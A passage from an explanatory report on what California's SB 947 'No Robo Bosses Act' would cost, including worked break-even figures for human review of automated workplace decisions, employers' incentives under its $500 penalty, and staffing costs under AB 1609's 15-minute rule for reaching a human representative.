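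In *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the bill to cost the state at least millions of dollars a year to administer. The committee based this on estimates for similar laws and on the April 2026 version of the bill, which would have let workers sue. It could not estimate the cost to the courts.

Neither committee estimated what private employers would pay. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned of significant compliance burdens and costly litigation, but gave no total in their statement to the Assembly committee. Legislators then removed workers' right to sue, which should have eased some of that concern. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the bill as introduced, argued that mandatory review could limit the software's efficiency gains.

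The break-even rule gives a rough idea of when this loss is worth accepting. Suppose corroborating a decision takes two hours at $60 an hour, or $120, and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors. If a wrongful dismissal costs the worker and the firm a combined $10,000, the review pays when more than 2% of dismissals would be wrong. For a written warning that does $300 of harm, it pays only when more than 67% would be wrong. SB 947 requires corroboration for both but doesn't set how long the check must take, so an employer can spend ten minutes on a warning and a day on a dismissal.

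Employers also have a financial reason to do too little review. The penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $120 and the employer counts only that penalty, skipping the review saves money if the chance of a penalty is below 24%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, but only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring the case. By contrast, a company that violates Article 22 of the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

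A deadline for reaching a person adds a different expense, which is spare staff time. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes another new state law, AB 1609, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. If calls average ten minutes and vary widely (*c*² = 1), the average wait for a single representative exceeds 15 minutes once that person is busy more than 60% of the time. To keep nearly every wait below that limit, the business would need even more spare time or a larger team that shares the calls. The Platform Work Directive's two-week limit for reviews gives platforms much more time to handle a busy day, but a driver whose account stays closed may lose two weeks' income.
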